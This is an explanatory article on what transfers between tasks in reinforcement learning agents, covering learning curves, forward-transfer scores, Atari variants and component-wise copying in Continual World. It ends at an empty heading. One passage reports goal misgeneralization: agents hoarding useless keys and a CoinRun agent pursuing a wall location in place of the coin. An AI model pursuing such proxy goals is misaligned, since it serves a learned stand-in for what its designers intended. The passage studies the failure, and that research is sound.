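# Reusable sub-skills in neural network agents: what carries over between tasks, and how anyone can tell

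## What it would mean for an agent to reuse a sub-skill

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots that walk and grasp and, in recent years, language models. It usually takes a lot of practice, so researchers try to carry what a system has learned on one task over to the next. They use the term "transfer" for the effect of earlier training on a later task, whether it helps or harms. Faster learning on the later task is not enough to show that the system has reused a sub-skill. If a robot that can already put a cup on a shelf learns to put a bottle in a bin faster than an untrained robot would, the natural explanation is that it reuses its ability to grasp, but several other explanations also fit.

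### Agents, rewards and values

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step, the agent observes the current state, such as its position in a maze and the positions of the walls and objects, and takes an action, such as moving left. The environment then changes to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designer has attached to the outcomes they want. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish).

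A reward that arrives later counts for less. Each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. The value function estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a given state if the agent keeps to its policy. Agents can learn these estimates from their own experience. After a step from state s to state s′ that brings reward r, one common rule changes the estimate V(s) as follows:

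V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

η sets the size of the correction, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and one that uses information from the next step. Over many repetitions, the rule passes value backwards from the reward to the states that lead to it.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, the value function or both are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps. Many agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. Training uses the critic's estimates to identify actions that turned out better than expected, and makes the actor more likely to repeat them. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

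### Two tasks that share a key

An agent sees a small maze from above, as an image, and has to fetch the key and open the door. It receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and nothing before that. Once it has mastered this task, its trainers move it to a maze where it has to fetch the key and open a chest. Compositional MiniGrid, a benchmark from *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has similar worlds and builds its tasks from subtasks such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and opening a box. Suppose the experienced agent learns the chest task with a fifth of the practice that a new agent needs. At least six things could explain the difference.

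The agent could be reusing visual features. The network has learned to pick out keys, walls and the agent's own figure from raw pixels, and the chest task needs the same detectors. The agent could also be reusing knowledge of how the environment works, such as that walls block the way and that touching a key puts it in the inventory. Some agents store this knowledge in an explicit model of the environment, while others store it implicitly in their weights.

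Exploration habits can also carry over. An untrained agent moves almost at random, and random steps tend to cancel out, so it may take a very long time to reach the key and then the chest. An agent trained on the door task already walks down corridors and bumps into objects, so it would find the chest sooner even if it had learned nothing about keys. Such habits matter a great deal in reinforcement learning because the current policy determines which states and learning signals the agent encounters (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*).

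Value estimates are a subtler candidate. If the door was 15 steps beyond the key, the old critic assigns a value of 0.86 to picking up the key. If the chest is 25 steps beyond the key, the correct value is 0.78, so the old estimate is nearly right before any training on chests. According to a mathematical result in Murphy's overview, when an agent keeps its values in a table, starting from a set of values Φ is equivalent to adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. If Φ comes from the door task, the added term is zero for a step along the old best route to the key, because Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) there, and a step away from the key brings a small penalty. With this added reward, an agent with a blank policy would learn to fetch the key quickly, even though it had inherited no procedure for fetching anything. Neural networks do not follow the table case exactly, but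 the same mechanism is at work when a copied critic trains a new actor.

The copied weights may also just be easier to train. The clearest evidence comes from image classification. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on new sets of images that had been cut into blocks and shuffled. In the extreme case they scrambled every pixel, so that no visual feature from the earlier training could help. As the blocks shrank, networks that started from random weights learned far more slowly, while the pretrained networks kept roughly the same speed. In *Transfusion* (2019), a study of medical images, part of the speed-up came solely from the better scale of the pretrained weights. Neither study involved an agent, so they show only that such an effect exists and can be large.

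The remaining candidate is that the network has learned a procedure for reaching the key from wherever the agent stands, and runs it again in the chest task. Of the six, only this is a sub-skill, meaning a learned procedure that solves part of a task and could be used in other tasks.

### Copying weights and hoping

An engineer who copies the whole trained network into the chest task transfers all six at once. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods partly by what knowledge they transfer. Its examples are objects that an engineer can pass from one agent to another, such as an expert's recorded experience, the probabilities with which an expert policy chooses its actions, or a function that scores states and actions. A set of weights is another such object. Knowing which object was transferred is useful, but it does not show which of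 its contents helped with the new task.

Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022) wrote in *CompoSuite* that, in the benchmarks then in use, "it remains unclear exactly what an agent can transfer between tasks", and that existing methods therefore mostly copied network weights in the hope that these held something reusable. They attributed the problem to the tasks as much as the methods, because nobody can say what an agent should carry from one task to another without knowing what the two have in common. In their own benchmark, every task combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, so the overlap between any two tasks is known in advance. Mendez and Eaton (2022) made the same complaint in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* and added that researchers had paid very little attention to whether reinforcement learning agents are modular at a basic level.

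In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) graded one transfer claim from each of 185 robotics papers and judged that 145 of them (78%) came with a comparison that isolates what was carried over. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication. They chose the papers by hand, so these figures describe that collection and not robotics as a whole. Even a clean comparison typically isolates a dataset, a simulator or a set of weights, and features, habits and procedures can remain mixed up inside the weights.

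It is still difficult to predict from theory when transfer will beat training on the target task alone, according to *Features are fate* (2024). The paper's analysis uses deep linear networks, a simplified kind in which researchers can follow the learned features exactly, which they cannot yet do for neural networks in general.

### Three conditions for reuse

Three conditions seem reasonable for judging whether the agent reuses "fetch the key", and it can meet one without the others.

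For an agent to reuse a sub-skill, the same learned piece must be causally used in both tasks. Its presence in the weights is not enough, because an agent might keep its old key-fetching machinery intact and learn the chest task along a different path through the network. Researchers can test for reuse by interfering with the piece and watching the behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments of this kind on an agent in a box-pushing game. Researchers found the internal representations with which the agent appeared to plan its route and overwrote them with those of a worse plan, and the agent carried out the worse plan. For the key, the corresponding test would disturb the suspected piece and check that fetching breaks down in both the door task and the chest task.

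Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, show why causality needs a test of its own. They gave five image networks 18 classes of pictures, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of stroke. The networks passed the test of reusability because a simple classifier could detect these concepts in their internal activity, even for unfamiliar classes. They passed the test of modularity because deleting one concept left the others detectable. But they failed the test of causality, which required that deleting a concept reduce the network to guessing on classes that depend on it. The deletion method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so the method may be at fault, and Lovering and Pavlick left the question open. Still, detecting "the key is to the left" in an agent's activations does not show that the agent acts on it.

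The sub-skill must also be separable from the task in which it was first learned. An agent could learn "key, then door" as a single habit, for example by following a route that passes over the key on its way to the door. If the door were removed, it might ignore the key. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) calls the desired property modularity, meaning that an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask regardless of exactly how it was solved. The paper also describes a drawback of modularity. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves the agent from relearning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, which a more flexible policy could have managed.

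Finally, the sub-skill must work in new combinations. The chest task described above is a poor test of this because the agent has never opened a chest. It may fail at that step even if it can reuse the skill of fetching the key. A better design trains the agent on "fetch the key, open the door" and, separately, on opening a chest with the key already in hand. It then tests "fetch the key, open the chest" with no further training. This is a held-out combination, meaning that the agent has learned every part but never practiced them together. Meinert and colleagues treat failing to learn reusable structure and failing to compose learned skills into a new plan as separate failures.

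### Sequences and stages

"Fetch the key, open the chest" has two parts, and the agent finishes one before starting the next. This is temporal composition. Most work on composition in reinforcement learning has studied this kind, mainly under the name of options, which are courses of action that extend over many steps. The same behaviour can also be divided within each step, where the agent has to locate its target, plan a route and turn the route into a movement. This is functional composition, in which the output of each stage is the input of the next, as with functions in a computer program.

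Mendez and Eaton illustrate the difference with a robot arm that picks up a can and places it elsewhere. The task can be divided in time into grasping, lifting and placing, which are active one at a time. The same arm could reuse these skills to put things on a shelf. The task can also be divided by function into detecting where to grasp, planning a trajectory and controlling the motors, which are all active together. A different arm could reuse the detection and planning parts for the same task and learn only the motor control anew. The two divisions are independent, so an agent could be modular in one and entangled in the other.

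This complicates the list of six. A stage that takes in an image and outputs the position of the key is a learned procedure, so under functional composition it may count as a sub-skill, although it looks a lot like a "feature". It differs from a detector that merely responds to yellow pixels because it gives the next planner a position it can use. Such cases can be decided by the three conditions, but not by what the stage is called.

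### Why it matters what carried over

The candidates on the list predict different behaviour once the situation changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening a chest brought reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Someone who had watched only the training mazes could have concluded that it had learned to "fetch a key when a chest needs one", but it had learned something closer to "collect keys".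 As long as keys are scarce, fetching keys only when needed and valuing them for their own sake look the same.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises this for mazes with up to ten keys and ten chests. It compares the true goal with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In some mazes both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, so scores from those mazes can't show which goal the agent has learned. In others, the proxy goal leads to long detours.

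Even the actor and the critic of one agent can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The critic learned to give its highest values to places beside that wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the spot its own critic rated highest. Copying the critic into a new game would therefore carry over a high value for walls, while copying the actor would carry over a habit of moving right.

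## Measuring transfer by scores and learning speed

Looking inside an agent and building a maze that separates two goals are both laborious, so researchers usually measure transfer in a simpler way. They train an experienced agent and an untrained one on the same task, test both at regular intervals, and compare their learning curves.

### Reading a learning curve

In the chest task, a learning curve plots the share of test episodes in which the agent opens the chest against the number of training steps. The height of the experienced agent's curve before any training on the chest is its zero-shot performance, which some papers call the jumpstart. The height after a set number of steps is the agent's performance after a fixed budget. Zhu and colleagues list further measures, including final performance, the area under the curve and the time to reach a threshold. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*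 (2026) sets the threshold at 0.9 times the average best success rate of agents trained from scratch (from random weights). According to Zhu and colleagues, a threshold close to the best possible score mostly measures mastery of the new task, and a low one mostly measures quick adaptation. Large and small budgets differ in the same way.

These measures can give opposite results for the same agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), researchers pretrained a critic on 64 robot tasks and then used it with new scenes and objects. The success rate started substantially higher than with an untrained critic. The gap had closed after one more iteration of training, and from then on the success rate was lower with the pretrained critic. A jumpstart score would show strong positive transfer, while a score taken later would show negative transfer.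 The researchers suggest that the pretrained network may have lost some of its capacity to learn, but they do not establish the cause.

### The forward transfer score

In continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns tasks one after another, the usual score compresses both curves into a single number. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, defined it for a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as hammering a screw or closing a window, with a million steps for each. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same definition:

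FT = (AUC − AUC of training from scratch) / (1 − AUC of training from scratch)

AUC ("area under the curve") here is the average success rate over all of training, between 0 and 1. The numerator is the gain from earlier training, and the denominator is the largest possible gain, which an agent would get by succeeding every time from the first step. If the experienced agent averages 0.7 and the agent trained from scratch averages 0.5, FT is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, or 40% of the largest possible gain.

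Suppose the untrained agent in the chest task fails until step 500,000 of a million and succeeds from then on, so its AUC is 0.5. An agent that needs a fifth of the practice fails until step 100,000, so its AUC is 0.9 and its FT is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The denominator makes the score depend heavily on how easy the task is. On an easy task with a baseline of 0.8, a rise to 0.9 gives 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. On a hard task with a baseline of 0.2, a rise to 0.3 gives 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Average success rises by 0.1 in both cases, but the first score is four times the second. With a baseline of 1 the score is undefined, and Wołczyk and colleagues left out tasks that easy.

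FT cannot exceed 1 but can fall well below −1. An agent that never succeeds scores −0.25 against a baseline of 0.2, −1 against a baseline of 0.5, and −4 against a baseline of 0.8. One method in Continual World kept all experience from earlier tasks in the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the agent learns. It scored −2.92 on a task that required pushing a puck, the same score as an agent that never succeeds against a baseline of about 0.745. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of −1.29 over 100 pairs of tasks for agents that copied the critic and trained only its last layer.

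Easy tasks can therefore dominate an average transfer score. Suppose earlier training lowers an agent's success rate from 0.8 to 0.7 on an easy task and raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 on a hard one. The transfer scores are −0.5 and 0.375, which average about −0.06, although the agent's average success rate rose by 0.1.

The score also doesn't capture the shape of the learning curve. One agent might open the chest in 70% of episodes from the start and never improve, while another might fail completely for 300,000 steps and then succeed every time. Both have an AUC of 0.7, and against a baseline of 0.5 both score 0.4. Their jumpstarts differ, at 0.7 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

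Some papers use the name "forward transfer" for other quantities, so their scores can't be compared directly. *ACCRUE* (2026), on robot control, uses it for the average success rate on the new task during training, and compares that with a single-task agent afterwards. An agent trained from scratch that averages 0.5 therefore has a "forward transfer" of 0.5, even though it has not trained on any earlier task. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026), which does not concern agents, the score is a ratio of the training times needed to reach 90% accuracy, and 1 means no transfer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), on language models that learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, uses the name for the effect of earlier tasks on a task the model has not yet trained on, which is closer to a jumpstart.

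### Choosing what to compare with

Every such score is relative to a baseline, and a weak baseline makes a method look better. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes this problem for agents that learn with the help of an existing controller, the "expert", because a badly tuned expert leaves the agent more room to improve on it. The definition of success can also depend on which methods are compared. Atari games give points rather than a success-or-failure result, so in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) set the success threshold at 90% of the average final score of the eight methods they were comparing. A different set of methods would have produced different success rates.

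Some tasks leave no room for transfer to help. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), which studies supervised training, not agents, tests for this by measuring how much extra training data on the target task helps. On one benchmark, ten times as much data raised accuracy by only 0.02 on average. The best of fourteen ways of reusing earlier weights added 0.005, which is within the noise between runs. An earlier measurement had shown gains of up to 0.96, but about 97% of that signal came from a flaw in the evaluation procedure.

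Comparison with a baseline trained from scratch can show that earlier training helped, but not that a particular method of reusing it did. *Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning for Reusing Local Transition Geometry* (2026) therefore separates its baselines into two groups. One group trains from scratch. The other gets the same earlier tasks, recorded experience and training budgets as the new method, and the paper treats comparison with this group as the most important for its claim about transfer. An advantage over this matched group cannot come merely from earlier training.

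Continual World sets a more demanding standard. For each task in a sequence of twenty, Wołczyk and colleagues identified the single earlier task that would have been the best preparation, then averaged the resulting scores. The average was 0.46, whereas training the same network on one task after another scored 0.20. They point out that an agent could beat 0.46 by combining knowledge from several earlier tasks, but a higher score would not prove that it had done so. In the 2022 study a new method reached 0.54, but the method included better exploration at the start of each task, and a reference value adjusted for that exploration was about as high.

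### Seventy-two versions of three Atari games

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) applies these measures to variants of Atari 2600 games. Many cartridges for the console came with switches that changed the rules. The original designers had built these variants by combining a few modifications, so the researchers did not have to invent related tasks and risk biasing the result.

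Space Invaders has five changes that can each be on or off. The player's cannon can be wider and easier to hit, the shields can move, the enemy bombs can zigzag, the bombs can fall faster, and the invaders can be invisible. The combinations make 32 variants. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall, has two paddle widths, three sets of rules and four options for the ball and wall, for 24 variants. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has two penalties for being hit, four traffic densities, and constant or random vehicle speeds, for 16 variants.

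Rusu and colleagues used Rainbow-IQN, an agent that estimates the value of each action from the screen image and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. They trained an expert from scratch on every variant for 200 million steps. They then tested the expert for each game's default version on all the other variants, both without further training and after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained a fresh agent for 10 million steps on each variant. They reported all results as a percentage of the score of the variant's own expert.

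In most variants the fine-tuned agent beat both the fresh agent and the default expert without fine-tuning. Different measures of transfer often gave very different results. On the Freeway variant with traffic one level heavier, the default expert scored 1.4% without fine-tuning, the fresh agent reached 23%, and the fine-tuned agent reached 91%. A jumpstart score would have missed nearly all of that benefit. But on the variant with the next level of traffic and the harsher penalty, the fine-tuned agent scored 0%, against 2.7% for the fresh one.

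A large percentage in this study can mean that transfer worked well or that the expert learned badly, because the experts were often far from the best possible play. When Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the default Space Invaders expert on default Space Invaders, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090, or 1,526% of its original score. There was no second task, so the gain came from more training, from the different training settings they tried for fine-tuning, or from both. On one variant with the "Timed Breakout" rules, where the player must break down a single wall as fast as possible, the default expert scored 163% without further training, but a fresh agent trained for 10 million steps also beat the variant's expert, at 115%.

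Malagón and colleagues later trained agents on one mode of Space Invaders or Freeway and fine-tuned them on another. They used a different learning algorithm, and most of the transfer scores were positive. In Space Invaders, however, agents first trained on the modes with fast bombs transferred poorly to the first three modes, which have slower bombs.

### Two changes at once

Rusu and colleagues used an analysis of variance to find out which rule changes explained the uneven zero-shot scores. This method divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources, which here were each change by itself and the interactions between changes. Changes interact when the effect of one depends on which others are in force.

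Interactions between changes were statistically significant in all three games. In Space Invaders, they accounted for more variation than the separate changes did (a sum of squares of 15.9 million, against 4.7 million for the five changes together). In Breakout, the separate changes accounted for more (0.66 million, against 0.21 million for the interactions). In Freeway, traffic density mattered most.

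The table shows how two changes can interact in individual variants. It gives the default expert's zero-shot score under each change alone and under both together. The last column is the product of the two single-change scores, which is the expected score if each change reduces the score by a fixed proportion regardless of the other.

| Game | Change A | Change B | A alone | B alone | Both | A × B |
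|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | a hit sends the chicken back to the kerb | random vehicle speeds | 99.9% | 54.9% | 39.4% | 54.9% |
| Breakout | narrower paddle | steerable ball | 55.3% | 50.6% | 12.8% | 27.9% |
| Space Invaders | moving shields | zigzagging bombs | 25.8% | 55.3% | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| Space Invaders | faster bombs | invisible invaders | 14.6% | 33.2% | 13.6% | 4.8% |

An agent can evidently handle change A, handle change B fairly well, and do much worse when both occur together. Freeway suggests that this can happen because the combination creates situations that neither change creates alone. The harsher penalty did not hurt the expert's performance in the default traffic, probably because vehicles seldom hit it there. Random speeds would lead to more collisions, and the penalty would then start to matter. If so, the expert's 99.9% never reflected any skill at recovering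 from a hit.

This result shows that performance on the parts may not predict performance on a combined task, but it is weak evidence that the agent lacked reusable sub-skills. In the two Space Invaders examples, the combined changes lowered the score less than multiplying their separate effects would predict. The statistical analysis also tests for departures from an additive model. If two changes each halve a score of 100, that model predicts 0 for both together, so a score of 25 counts as an interaction even though each change had its usual effect. Interactions were also significant in the scores of experts trained from scratch, so some combinations are simply harder games for this agent.

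Most importantly, the default expert had never practised change A or change B, so it had no learned solutions to combine. These variants are therefore not held-out combinations, which more recent robot benchmarks provide.

### Why a positive score fits every explanation

The agent that learned the chest task in a fifth of the time had an FT of 0.8. Any of the six candidates from the key example, from visual features to a procedure for fetching the key, could produce that number, because each can help the agent succeed earlier and FT measures only when it succeeds.

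The shape of the learning curve can rule out a few explanations for transfer. Weights that are only easier to train cannot raise the jumpstart, because the agent has not yet trained on the new task. In an actor-critic agent, a transferred critic cannot raise it either, because the actor chooses actions without the critic. Features, exploration habits and procedures all remain possible explanations for a higher jumpstart.

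Another clue is whether it matters which task the agent learned first. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forward transfer (FT) for all 100 ordered pairs of ten robot tasks. Scores depended much more on the task being learned (a standard deviation of 0.21 between task averages) than on the earlier task (0.07). Pulling a peg out sideways, for example, became easier to learn after almost any other task. This suggests a general benefit rather than a skill that only certain tasks teach, but all ten tasks require the arm to reach for something, so a shared reaching skill would produce a similar pattern. Wołczyk and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of "low-level transfer", the reuse of features and weights, and leave aside the composition of behaviour.

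Researchers disagree on what a higher score measures. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) treats a version of forward transfer (FT) as an agent's ability to use knowledge from earlier tasks. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to quantify plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things. These abilities differ, because a network could keep its plasticity while reusing very little of what it learned before.

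Language models can also improve on new tasks without the scores showing why. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved a model on six benchmarks. Four of them came out after the researchers had collected the training data, and the gains on these ranged from 7.6 to 20 percentage points. On two benchmarks, the model used a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that wasn't used in training, and it gained more than 14 points on each. Memorised tasks or familiarity with one harness can't explain all of these gains. They could still come from better debugging, more persistence, or tidier use of the command line.

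### Why a zero or negative score does not show that nothing carried over

Wołczyk and colleagues also trained agents on the same task twice in a row. On the puck-pushing task, forward transfer (FT) was −0.01, although one would expect a high score because the agent already has a solution in its weights.

This happened because the training procedure emptied the replay buffer between the two rounds of training, and the agent then took random actions for 10,000 steps to refill it. Learning from this random experience damaged the agent's existing policy. With one output layer shared by both rounds, the score was −0.03 when the researchers emptied the buffer and 0.64 when they kept it. Malagón and colleagues saw similarly low scores with the same type of algorithm on a newer version of the robot tasks. On the Atari games, where their algorithm has no replay buffer, training twice on the same task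 always gave clearly positive scores, though some were well short of 1.

An agent can also have a useful sub-skill but use it at the wrong moment. For example, an agent that fetches the key perfectly but always carries it to where the door used to be would do worse on the chest task than an untrained agent that wanders. Its FT would be negative until further training redirected it.

Scores taken only at the end of training can hide such a loss. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "worst transfer", which compares an agent's return on a task just before a stretch of training with its lowest return during that stretch. An agent that drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and recovers to 0.8 has a final change of 0 and a worst change of −0.7. The agent may have recovered quickly because the old solution survived in its weights, or it may have relearned the task from the beginning.

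In the repeated robot tasks, the score also rose without a change to the starting weights. The average FT over the ten tasks went from 0.38 to 0.61 when the agent explored with its existing policy at the switch instead of at random.

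## Copying one part of an agent at a time

A single score for the whole agent cannot separate the six candidates, but an engineer can copy one part at a time. For the chest task, the engineer could copy only the critic from the door task, start the actor from random weights, and let the agent begin with random actions, as an untrained agent would. Any head start over an agent with nothing copied must then come from the critic. Repeating the experiment with only the actor, and then with only the way of exploring learned on the door task, gives each part its own transfer score.

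This method separates the agent's parts, not the kinds of knowledge they hold. Copying a critic transfers its value estimates, features and weight scale together, so telling their effects apart requires further controls.

### One hundred pairs of robot tasks

In a 2022 study, Wołczyk and colleagues applied the method to the ten robot-arm tasks of Continual World. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains the actor both to earn reward and to keep its actions varied. SAC normally begins each task with 10,000 random actions, which fill the replay buffer. The parts that can carry over are therefore the critic's weights, the actor's weights, and the exploration policy, in which case the old policy chooses those first 10,000 actions.

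The researchers ran all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, including each task followed by itself, with ten random seeds. Each network had four hidden layers and an output layer. By default each task got a new output layer, so copying a network meant copying its four hidden layers (the body). The table gives forward transfer (FT) for each combination. A pair counts as positive or negative only if its 90% confidence interval excludes zero.

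| Carried over | Average FT, all 100 pairs | Average FT, 90 pairs of different tasks | Positive / negative / unclear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.20 | 0.19 | 54 / 5 / 41 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 0.06 | 28 / 9 / 63 |
| Actor | 0.06 | 0.05 | 30 / 5 / 65 |
| Actor and exploration | 0.16 | 0.14 | 39 / 3 / 58 |
| Actor and critic | 0.27 | 0.25 | 58 / 4 / 38 |
| Critic and exploration | 0.30 | 0.28 | 64 / 2 / 34 |
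| All three | 0.35 | 0.32 | 70 / 1 / 29 |
| Critic, body frozen | −1.29 | −1.30 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The critic contributed most. The actor, where one would expect to find a procedure for grasping or pushing, contributed least and made no clear difference in 65 pairs. This is partly because the agent used a new output layer. When it kept the actor's old output layer, the actor's contribution doubled to 0.12. Keeping the critic's old output layer had the opposite effect, lowering its contribution to 0.15 and raising the number of harmed pairs from 5 to 19. A plausible reason is that the actor's last layer turns features into arm movements, which every task needs, while the critic's last layer turns them into values specific to the old task.

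### What the sums suggest

The three separate contributions add up to 0.35, the same as the score for copying all three. Wołczyk and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to the combinations, and its errors were at most 5% of the measured transfer. They found this surprising and had no explanation for it.

An actor's old skill might survive only if the old critic keeps training it, because a new critic gives poor feedback at first and could ruin a good policy. If that happened often, the gain from copying both networks would exceed the sum of the gains from copying each alone. On average over 100 pairs it does not, but the average could hide some pairs where the two networks help each other and others where they interfere.

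As in the 2021 experiments, transfer depended more on the task being learned than on the earlier one. General preparation, or a reaching skill common to all ten tasks, would explain this better than skills shared only by particular pairs of tasks.

The averages can also be used to estimate how much an agent gains when the "new" task is the one it has just learned. The 100 pairs average 0.35, so their scores sum to 35. The 90 pairs of different tasks average 0.32 and sum to 28.8. That leaves 6.2 for the ten same-task pairs, or about 0.6 each. Because the published averages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.7. This is a more realistic reference point than the theoretical maximum of 1, because even an agent that has already solved the task loses ground when training restarts. The 0.32 from a different task is about half the gain from having already learned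 the same task.

The same subtraction measures the benefit of copying each part, with an uncertainty of about 0.1. Exploring with the old policy gives a benefit of roughly 0.36 if the task is the same and 0.06 if it is different. The figures for the critic are 0.29 and 0.19. The exploration benefit is mostly specific to the task, as expected if the old policy simply carries out its old solution. The critic keeps about two-thirds of its benefit on a different task, so most of that benefit can't depend on the learned value of reaching one particular goal.

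### How ClonEx-SAC reached 0.54

Wołczyk and colleagues used these results to design ClonEx-SAC, a method for longer sequences. After each task, the agent stores 10,000 states together with the actor's action probabilities in them. While it learns later tasks, a penalty discourages the actor from departing from these stored probabilities, a technique called behavioural cloning. At the start of each task, the agent also tries out all its earlier policies and uses the one that earns the most reward to choose its first actions. The method does not constrain the critic, since doing so made results worse.

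On a sequence of twenty tasks, forward transfer (FT) rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and the final success rate across all tasks rose from 80% to 87%. The 0.18 is PackNet's score. PackNet had the best final success rate until then, and it protects old tasks by freezing some of the network's weights after each one.

The sequence consists of ten tasks followed by the same ten again. On the ten tasks without the repetition, ClonEx-SAC scored 0.44 and cloning with random exploration scored 0.41, with overlapping confidence intervals. On all twenty tasks, the scores were 0.54 and 0.36. If the first ten tasks go as they do in the short sequence, the second ten must average about 0.64 for ClonEx-SAC, which is close to the same-task reference, and 0.31 with random exploration. Much of the gain on the twenty tasks therefore came from an agent that met a familiar task, found the policy that already solved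 it and used that policy to collect its first data. The agent reused a whole policy and did not combine parts. Meinert and colleagues add that the benefit of exploring with old policies varies between task pairs and methods, and was negligible for PackNet.

Cloning had no clear effect on transfer in the two-task experiments, but on the ten-task sequence it raised forward transfer (FT) to 0.41, from 0.31 for an agent that just kept training. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the agent may accumulate knowledge from several tasks and draw on whatever is most relevant. Another explanation they suggest is that the cloning penalty pushes the network towards more general features.

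### When a good policy makes the old critic redundant

More recent work shows that a pretrained critic does not always help. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations of six robot-arm tasks and then improved them by reinforcement learning. They compared a critic pretrained on the demonstrations with one that started from random weights. Pretraining the critic brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared as training went on.

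The researchers' explanation is that a pretrained critic learns the value of actions under the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning needs values under the better policy the agent will end up with. These values differed even when the pretrained policy already succeeded nearly every time. Giving the critic better data helped more. When they filled the replay buffer with practice runs by several different policies, each trained to imitate the same demonstrations, performance was 26% better on average than with a pretrained critic.

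This is consistent with the 2022 result, because the tasks did not change between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the agent kept both a competent policy and the demonstrations. It shows that the critic's contribution depends on what else the agent has, and a critic seems to matter most when the actor still has nearly everything to learn.

### Freezing the copied critic

In most of these experiments the copied weights kept changing during training, which is called fine-tuning. Freezing them, so that only the remaining layers learn, looks like a stricter test of whether the agent reuses what it has learned. If the old features are good enough, the agent should only need to train a new last layer on top of them.

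With the critic's body frozen, transfer was negative even in the ten pairs in which the task stayed the same. The same weights gave transfer of +0.20 when they could change, so the harm came from freezing them. Wołczyk and colleagues give two reasons specific to reinforcement learning. The actor learns from the critic, so a critic that can't adapt misleads it. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions for the next step, so its errors feed back into its training.

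They then froze different layers of the critic's body:

| Frozen layers of the critic's body | Average FT |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.07 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.28 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.82 |
| All four | −1.29 |

Freezing the two early layers did far more damage than freezing the two late ones. Image networks usually show the opposite pattern, because their early layers detect edges and textures that are useful for any picture. Wołczyk and colleagues conjecture that the critic learns fairly abstract skills in its later layers and has to rewire the early ones to connect them to a new task. These agents receive twelve numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, rather than images. A simpler explanation may be that the early layers have to adjust because a number that located a puck in one task locates a window handle in the next.

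Engineers can easily carry the image-network assumption into robot control. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) copies only the first layer of the critic and restarts everything else, on the grounds that this layer handles input common to all tasks. The freezing results don't rule out copying that layer as a starting point, but they give no reason to expect it to be the most reusable.

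### Transplanting layers between Atari games

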